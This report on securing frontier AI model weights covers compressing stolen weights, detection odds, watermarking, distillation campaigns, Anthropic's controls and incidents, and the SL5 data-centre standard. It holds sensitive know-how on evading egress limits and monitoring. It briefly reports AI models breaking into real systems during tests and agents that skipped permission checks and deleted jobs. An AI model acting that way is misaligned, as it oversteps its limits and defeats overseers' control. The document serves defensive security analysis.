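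### What compression changes

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually no more than fourfold, because the compressed model must still answer quickly and well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later by training it further. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a thief could make the file this way. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a list of typical patterns, then restored the model and retrained it briefly. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

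| Model | Bits per parameter | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

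The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model lost 22 points at elevenfold compression, possibly because it was repaired with only 50 million tokens of further training, compared with a billion for the smaller model. At the two milder settings, an existing compression method did about as well on the larger model, so the new method's advantage appears mainly at extreme settings.

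The paper's abstract gives a compression range of 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", but the team did not test how well models performed at the upper end. For Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, they found that the restored weights were very similar to the originals even at 160-fold compression. They lacked the resources to check whether the restored model could still answer questions. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would increase the risk to frontier labs, but the largest model they tested on exam questions had seven billion parameters.

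A lab planning its defences can reasonably assume that a thief could compress the weights tenfold, though a hundredfold is an unproven worst case. The formula can also count compression twice, because many models in commercial use already take up one byte per parameter or less, and a thief who starts from such a file cannot compress it as much further.

### The odds of finishing unnoticed

Brown and colleagues treat the theft as a race against discovery. If the lab has the same probability *p* of noticing the thief on each day, and the theft takes *T* days, the probability of success is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. For the trillion-parameter model leaking at one megabyte per second, this gives:

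| Chance of detection per day | Success without compression (23 days) | Success with tenfold compression (2.3 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 31% | 89% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 60% |

The paper uses 0.1 per cent, a rate at which the lab almost never catches the thief in time, with or without compression. Compression matters most to a lab that monitors its systems fairly well, because compression can undo most of the protection that monitoring and the egress limit provide together.

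The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that sending more data per day doesn't make a thief more likely to be caught, which is doubtful. It also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights, which the thief would have to run on the lab's own servers, where somebody might notice. It starts when the thief already has the unencrypted weights, so the percentages are not the odds for a whole operation.

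### Three defences built into the weights

The same team tested three changes to the weights. One was extra training that makes the weights less alike and so harder to compress. It raised the compressed size for a given quality by 3 to 10 per cent, so a theft that would have taken ten days would take eleven at most.

Another defence was to keep rearranging the weights while the model runs, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. A model can give the same answers with different weights, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 give the same product. But a thief can use the unchanged product to line the pieces up. The team showed that a thief could recover a single layer this way with little effort. Recovering a whole model at once proved much harder, so the defence may still slow the thief down.

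The team had the most success with a *forensic watermark*, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the lab made that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the record was still fully readable after further training. The team did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but if the lab obtains the stolen copy, it can identify which data centre leaked it. The lab might obtain a copy from a company that sold the model, but not from an intelligence service that ran it on a closed network.

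In the last step, the thief runs the stolen model on its own computers, where the lab has no control. The lab can only make the copy less useful beforehand. If it keeps the architecture and the serving software on different systems from the weights, one break-in does not yield all three. Export controls on advanced chips can hinder only large-scale use of the stolen model.

### Known leaks and thefts

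The best-known leak of model weights followed a limited release, not a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and within days developers were running the smallest version on laptops.

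The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. In both cases someone passed on weights the developer had supplied, so no egress limit at Meta or Mistral would have prevented either leak.

In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, they used stolen internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to reach the company's development systems (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks blames the first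 breach on a well-known, financially motivated group. The hackers apparently wanted access to AI models, which criminals resell while the victim pays the bill.

Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. On 9 November it reported that the October intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the models as unfinished weights. Fireworks has not said whose models they were or whether the intruders copied them in full. Nothing published so far suggests that a leading lab's closed model was among them.

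The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, that finding needs a small qualification, because criminals have probably reached some companies' unfinished weights. There is still no confirmed theft of a leading closed model.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice. A lab that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the breach of its staff forum. Fireworks knew it had been attacked and hired investigators, but needed a month to find out that models were affected. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret for that year would be 73 per cent.

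The lack of public reports is some evidence that nobody has stolen a model to sell or publish it, because buyers and users would soon talk. LLaMA, for example, spread across the internet within days. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that no state is secretly using a stolen model.

### How distillation works

To distil a "teacher" model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The most useful answers include the teacher's *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps it writes before its final answer, because the student can then also learn how to work through a problem. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers.

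Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. In the United States, OpenAI has noted that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The student model still needs its own weights, chips and training, and it usually performs worse than the teacher. Egress limits don't protect against distillation, because the lab sells the teacher's answers to customers.

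### The advisory of September 2026

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based groups of copying American models on an industrial scale. He said this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

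The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. US labs do not offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and spread their requests over several cloud services. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about this, but they do not claim the government ordered it.

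Some of the advisory's claims are weaker than others. The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development work. But a large number of requests shows only that the companies wanted the answers, not how much of a finished model's ability came from them. The section on DeepSeek also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain the discrepancy, though the agencies don't say so.

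They recommend that labs look for suspicious patterns, quietly change their answers to suspected distillers, and share their findings with each other and with cloud providers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts with synchronized activity. Labs can then require proof of identity, show less of the model's reasoning, vary its style, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. They can also add controlled random noise to answers, which makes the model harder to copy but less accurate.

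These measures will sometimes affect legitimate customers. A law firm that has a model read contracts all night would show some of the same signs, and it could receive worse answers without knowing why. The agencies recommend that a lab tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes a model's responses, since these testers might otherwise publish results for a model that ordinary customers never see.

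### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own counts the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says it has found and disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. These are five of the advisory's six (all but StepFun), plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gives totals for five of the seven.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
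|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ, so the daily averages are a better comparison than the totals. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 850 per account, far more than a person would type but not unusual for a company's software. This helps explain why such accounts are hard to identify. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

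Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Some of the forwarded requests contained confidential Chinese and Russian material, which thus reached an American lab. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

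Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders cannot check its counts or how it traced the accounts. The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's main accusation, but the two differ on Claude Fable 5. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from this model, which was Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. Anthropic mentions Fable in only one distillation case, which concerns Zhipu.

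Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can ban the accounts together. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful for training. Users who appear to be reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country may have to prove who they are.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless on 9 September and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In a longer version of the statement, the ministry argued that American labs' geographic restrictions are themselves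 unfair (Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the charge the same day but said she had not read the reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*).

The commerce ministry has a point about double standards, given Musk's admission and the many Chinese models that anyone may build on. But training on a model with published weights is different from using false identities to get around a ban. In Xinhua's report, the ministry does not address the fake accounts or stolen credit cards. It defends distillation in general more than it denies that these companies distilled American models.

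### Whether guarding the weights is still worthwhile

For some purposes, guarding a model's weights is nearly pointless, because a rival can learn much of what the model does by asking it questions. A company that wants to sell a good coding assistant can get far with distillation, at little risk. It can also give the resulting model away. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, and anyone can now download Kimi K3.

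Distillation works only on models that the distiller can query. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Attempts may have gone unnoticed, but a foreign company would first need an approved customer's access. Someone who steals weights, by contrast, can take a restricted or unreleased model and run it without the lab's safeguards or monitoring.

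Safeguards on a public model can also hinder distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. If Zhipu had held Fable's weights, it could have tried to train those safeguards away. A state that wants the most dangerous abilities of the most capable models therefore still has good reason to steal weights.

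Some people worry that blocking distillation will push rivals towards theft. Zhipu's response to being blocked gives this a little support, because its staff looked for an easier route. They switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model, expressly because they thought these had weaker safeguards. But both models were public, and there is no evidence that the staff considered a break-in.

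Stealing weights is also a much bigger step than opening false accounts, because it needs different skills, carries the risk of arrest and sanctions, and may be beyond a company without a state's help. An intelligence service could provide that help, and would probably want the weights whether or not distillation still worked. The temptation to steal them should grow most if every leading lab blocked distillation at about the same time, because rivals could then no longer switch to a less guarded model. Labs that plan to block it together would be wise to tighten the protection of their weights first. Stolen weights would also make distillation possible again, since thieves could query their own copy of the model as often as they liked and read its full chain of thought.

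## How well the labs are protected now

Anthropic, which has published more about its security than any other leading lab, says it cannot yet protect its model weights from the most capable states and does not believe any other leading developer can either. Most of what outsiders know about the labs' defences comes from the companies' own documents and from security failures.

### What the developers have promised

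Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a policy on severe risks from their models, and all five cover theft. The policies differ in how clearly they identify the attackers each company intends to stop.

| Developer | Policy | Promise about theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Strong protection from most attackers, but not from states that target it or from insiders with access to the weights |
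| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Security controls for highly capable models, not tied to a class of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Protection from hacking for high-risk models, with limits on cost and feasibility at the highest risk level |
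| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Protection from motivated attackers who do not work for a state |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other four companies may also have changed their promises since 2025.

Google DeepMind's policy is the only one of the five built on RAND's security levels. It recommends SL4, the lowest level designed to stop standard state operations, only for models that could fully automate AI research. It recommends SL2, which should stop an individual professional hacker, for models that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. None of the five policies promises to keep out a state's highest-priority operations.

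### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic protects its most capable models at its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is a different standard from RAND's similarly named SL3.

In the February edition of the report, Anthropic describes ASL-3 weights as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It then excludes three kinds of attacker:

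- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks using zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

The third exclusion matters most when comparing ASL-3 with RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders as well as criminal groups. A lab could therefore meet every ASL-3 requirement and still fall short of SL3.

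Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. It had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). The change also excluded, for example, an employee with access to the weights who takes a bribe from a competitor. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic's statement that no leading developer meets the higher standard is plausible, but Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' defences, and the statement makes the company's own shortfall look normal. According to ai.rud.is, the August report gives reasons the problem may get worse. The labs are adding data centres from providers whose security varies, and AI models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Blocking distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities also makes stealing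 the weights more attractive.

Meanwhile, the models have become more valuable. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has an internal model, known only as "Model 2", which appears more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and which it does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the theft of this model would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 is no longer good enough. Anthropic has probably strengthened individual measures since 2025, but its security standard still does not cover state attackers.

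### Ten controls on the weights

Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights, and the February edition briefly explains each one. The best known is *two-party approval*, which requires a second employee to agree before anyone can access the weights, so a thief who has taken over one engineer's account still needs a colleague to approve the request. Under a plan Anthropic published in 2024, the person asking would also have to give a reason and confirm the request on a hardware device, and the access would be temporary.

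The weak point is that the colleague may approve a request out of habit. Anthropic found a similar problem when its coding tool asked staff to approve commands. Staff reviewed them poorly, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people stopped paying attention. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer, so colleagues should review them more carefully.

Another control, *binary allowlisting*, lets employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved. This prevents malware from a phishing email from starting, even if no security product recognises it. But an attacker can still try to misuse an approved program or tamper with its next update. Engineers also need tools that run code they have just written, and those tools can run an attacker's code too.

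Anthropic uses hardware security keys for signing in. Each key works only with particular web addresses, so an attacker cannot use a fake sign-in page to capture a login that works on the real one. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems (egress limits), but it does not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out whether copying a model would take hours or months.

The other six controls mostly limit what an attacker can do after getting in. The right-hand column lists general weaknesses of such measures, not known flaws at Anthropic.

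| Control | What it does | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices sign in to systems that hold weights | Take over an approved device |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop people saving weights to storage outside Anthropic's control | Send the data out by another route |
| Hourly sign-in | Makes holders of privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour | Steal each new session, or use the hour to set up lasting access |
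| Network segmentation | Separates sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Use a permitted connection between them |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs in one place and flags unusual activity | Work slowly and imitate normal use |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even with valid credentials | Work from a machine inside an approved network |

The network source rules guard against forged tokens like those in the 2023 email thefts, and hourly sign-in adds to this protection. An attacker who controlled a machine inside the approved network and could send out one megabyte per second would move 3.6 gigabytes in a one-hour session, less than 0.2 per cent of a two-terabyte model. Copying the rest would take more than 550 further sessions, unless the attacker used the first one to install a program that kept running.

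In the August edition, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, according to ai.rud.is. The February list had one marked redaction, on two-party approval. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it means readers know that most of the controls have some limitation without knowing how serious it is.

### The SL3 assessment of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

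In response to the report, Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Gupta includes this response in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* but gives no reply from OpenAI.

Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for the two companies' ratings, and the public does not know who did the assessments or which systems they covered. But Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, the former White House cybersecurity official who described the Salt Typhoon intrusions, said the labs "could do a lot more".

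Anthropic's own documents also support the rating. Its standard does not cover insiders with access to the weights, so the company probably does not meet all of SL3. OpenAI has made no similarly detailed admission, so its rating depends more on the anonymous sources and on Rosen.

A lab that missed a single SL3 requirement would rate below SL3 even if it had some SL4 measures. "Just below SL3" could therefore describe a fairly strong defence with one gap or a weaker defence with many. Either way, the lab could not be confident of stopping even a standard state operation.

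### Whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders

Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Some employees of a cloud provider can physically reach its servers, and others manage the software that runs on them. Critics have argued that Anthropic was breaking its own security commitment because it could not protect Claude's weights from these employees.

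The critics start from Anthropic's promise to protect the weights from corporate espionage. Cloud providers are companies too, and some develop competing models. If a provider's managers decided to steal Claude, they could order staff to copy the weights from a machine running it. The critics doubt that Anthropic could prevent this and conclude that it was not meeting ASL-3.

Whether Anthropic is keeping its promise depends partly on the definition of an insider. A technician at a cloud provider has access to systems that process the weights and might therefore count as a sophisticated insider, a threat outside the promise's scope. Anthropic would then be keeping its promise, but the promise would not cover threats from many people whom Anthropic does not employ and cannot vet itself.

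An Anthropic employee took the view in a public reply that ASL-3 does cover partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic is highly protected against them. The employee called this a personal impression and admitted not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. The employee thus accepted much of the critics' reading of the commitment but disagreed with them about how well Anthropic is protected.

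Neither side has published enough to settle those facts. Several of the ten controls apply to Anthropic's own devices and sign-ins, so they would do little against someone who works for the provider and can open the server. Protection from that person depends on the provider's own checks and on confidential computing, which leaves the AI chips' memory unencrypted. The reply also does not address what happens if a provider's senior managers authorise the access themselves.

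Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, which made a formal breach harder to allege. Earlier versions defined ASL-3 partly by a list of required controls, which Anthropic now calls "overly rigid". The new version describes what the safeguards "aim to be". Anthropic can now replace outdated measures more freely, but critics have fewer specific requirements to test.

Anthropic is also building its own data centres. In October 2026, it expanded its goals to include physical security at data centres and the security of machines that it runs without a cloud provider's software. As it moves models to such machines, it will depend less on other companies' staff and more on its own ability to hire and supervise people with physical access to the hardware.

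### Access failures in 2026

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. The contractors worked for companies that Anthropic pays to label training data. A few of them had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to the restricted model Mythos Preview.

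The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The company says nobody reached model weights or customers' data. The incident is fairly good evidence that Anthropic can respond quickly, but the warning came from outside, which suggests that its monitoring was weak.

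An API key gives access to a model's answers but not its weights, so the main danger was distillation (training another model on those answers), as thezvi also argues. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the model trained on them improves on high-risk tasks. A program sending one request a minute would collect about 20,000 transcripts in two weeks. There is no public evidence that the contractors did this.

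The same investigation of labelling platforms found a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from these vendors ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

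Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted by The Next Web. A foreign intelligence service could exploit such an oversight, because placing a worker in a labelling company is probably easier than placing an engineer at Anthropic.

Another failure concerned outgoing connections. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incidents show that a supposedly closed environment can have an open connection for some time before anyone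 notices. They are not evidence that Anthropic's egress limits failed, because the test environment was separate from its weight storage.

Anthropic's internal monitoring has gaps too. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company did not monitor that employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake. Staff discovered the agents because of the deletions, an obvious disruption that a thief copying data would try to avoid.

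Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. But according to the August report, its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers. Someone who knew about these gaps could work where they would not be monitored.

Anthropic disclosed most of these incidents voluntarily, so its long list of known failures does not prove that it is less secure than its rivals. A lab that publishes less will have fewer known failures even if its defences are worse.

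### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see most of the changes to Anthropic's policy because the company publishes marked-up copies. They can also see whether it meets the deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI checking them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of major security improvements.

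These deadlines are not binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes Anthropic as calling the goals "no hard commitments", though the company accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large, top-level research teams as soon as early 2027. That is several months before the deadline for the main security improvements, so its most valuable models may arrive before the planned protection.

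Established security audits offer some independent evidence. Auditors use standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 to check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, but they do not test whether a foreign intelligence service could break in. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with such standards, which is a weaker claim than saying it has passed an audit.

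The most useful details remain private, including the egress limits, the redacted caveats and the assessments behind the *Financial Times* report. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but did not do so for the August edition, according to thezvi.

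After the July disclosure, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the three incidents were the only ones. In a follow-up letter, his office listed these among the questions the company had not fully answered.

Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them more access than outside testers usually get. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for such evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures, according to Daily Sabah. In its public roadmap, Anthropic promises them access to "models and internal information" but does not specify whether they may test the defences around the weights.

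## What it would take to keep out the most capable states

No lab claims to have reached SL5, the RAND security level that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A group of engineers has drafted a design for SL5 that would change how labs build data centres, buy chips and hire staff.

### The SL5 standard

The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this does not mean that they endorse all of it or that their companies will follow it. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

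The first version, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A lab can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot easily add radio shielding to a finished building or a security circuit to a finished chip. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, likewise argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

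| Area | Main requirements | Why a lab must settle them early |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | No connection to outside networks; a hardware limit on data leaving the machines that hold the weights | They determine where a lab can train models and how its sites exchange data |
| Machines | AI chips that protect their own memory, encrypt their links to other chips and resist tampering | Chip makers must design these features in before production |
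| Buildings | Unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, double-door entrances | They are part of the construction |
| Supply chains | Inspection of parts, continuous checks on suppliers, several suppliers where possible | Contracts must cover the suppliers' own suppliers too |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, monitoring, two people for critical operations | Thorough vetting may need government help or new laws |

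The standard is mainly for a lab whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. A model may then be worth more to the lab for doing research than as a product, so the standard describes a network for the lab's own work, with no public users. A lab could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres.

### One question's route through an isolated data centre

To ask the lab's best model why an experiment failed, a researcher would leave her phone outside, pass through two interlocking doors and use a wired terminal. The standard calls this secured area a *Red Zone* and bases its construction rules on those for the rooms where US officials handle intelligence secrets. A Red Zone has no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and its walls block sound and radio signals.

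A user's question travels to the data centre through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. A flaw in one device would not expose the traffic, because the other has encrypted it too. The line connects only the lab's own secured sites, so nobody can reach it from the internet.

At the data centre, the question enters a *weight enclave*, a separate network for the machines that hold the weights. These machines run only programs that the lab has tested and signed. The question stays encrypted until it reaches an AI chip, which decrypts it internally. The chip also stops the server it is installed in (the *host*) from reading the memory that contains the weights.

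The model then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The enclave can delete the reasoning, which saves capacity at the exit and leaves less material for distillation. The chip encrypts the answer, which then leaves through a device that physically limits how much data can pass per second. The limit still works if an intruder takes over the servers behind it, as long as the device is sound.

The lab has to set the limit on outbound data low enough to prevent a theft but high enough for its own work. A thousand AI agents that each send 50 tokens a second out of the enclave, at about four bytes per token, need 200 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a two-terabyte model could leak in 116 days. If the enclave deletes the agents' reasoning and only a tenth of the tokens leave, the lab can lower the limit to 20 kilobytes per second, and the theft would take more than three years. Compressing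 the weights would shorten both times. The standard does not yet recommend a figure for the limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar limit for checking compliance with AI treaties. A group of, say, 128 AI chips would have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The chips could then answer questions in text but could not efficiently take part in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

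The same limit makes it hard for a lab to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange far more data than a text service does. The standard forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires staff to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. It mentions one speculative workaround, in which sites train separately and exchange a day's updates on drives, but says that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule.

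### Where the isolation breaks down

An isolated data centre still needs new software, repairs, fresh data and people. Each of these gives an attacker a way in.

#### Software and data from outside

The software at a leading lab can run to billions of lines of code, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report. Nobody can check that much by hand. A signature on a program proves who approved it, but the program may still contain a flaw the reviewer missed. The best remedy, which the standard requires, is to put very little software in the enclave.

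AI chips accept updates to their built-in software if the manufacturer has signed them. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could produce malicious updates the chips would accept, much as Storm-0558 forged access tokens. The thief would still have to get the update into the isolated network, perhaps by slipping it into a routine delivery.

States have attacked isolated networks before. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that could spread on USB drives and had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant with no internet connection. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet shows more about the danger of sabotage than about theft, because it only had to get in and break things, while someone stealing a model also has to get terabytes of data out.

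Training data can also contain attacks, such as instructions aimed at the model that reads it or examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. The standard requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate area, scan it automatically, and have people review suspicious items. According to the standard, no existing method reliably detects such content from a sophisticated attacker.

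#### Repairs and new chips

A technician who replaces a broken machine gets close to the weights. The standard requires at least two fully vetted people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and one of them must escort any outside technician. The escort may not understand everything the technician does, so the chips also have to resist tampering.

Strong protection can also hinder the lab's own engineers. *AI Security Priorities* reports that companies lack suitable monitoring tools and don't yet know how to investigate an incident on a machine whose memory they cannot inspect. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that the fast networks between AI chips also have no points where a security team can inspect or block traffic. An intruder inside the cluster might therefore move weights between machines unnoticed, though the exit limit would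 still apply.

Chips may be compromised before they reach the lab. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The report warns that China could hide malicious parts in American data centre equipment. To guard against such tampering, the SL5 standard includes supplier checks, X-rays, electrical tests and trials of sample chips before the lab accepts a delivery.

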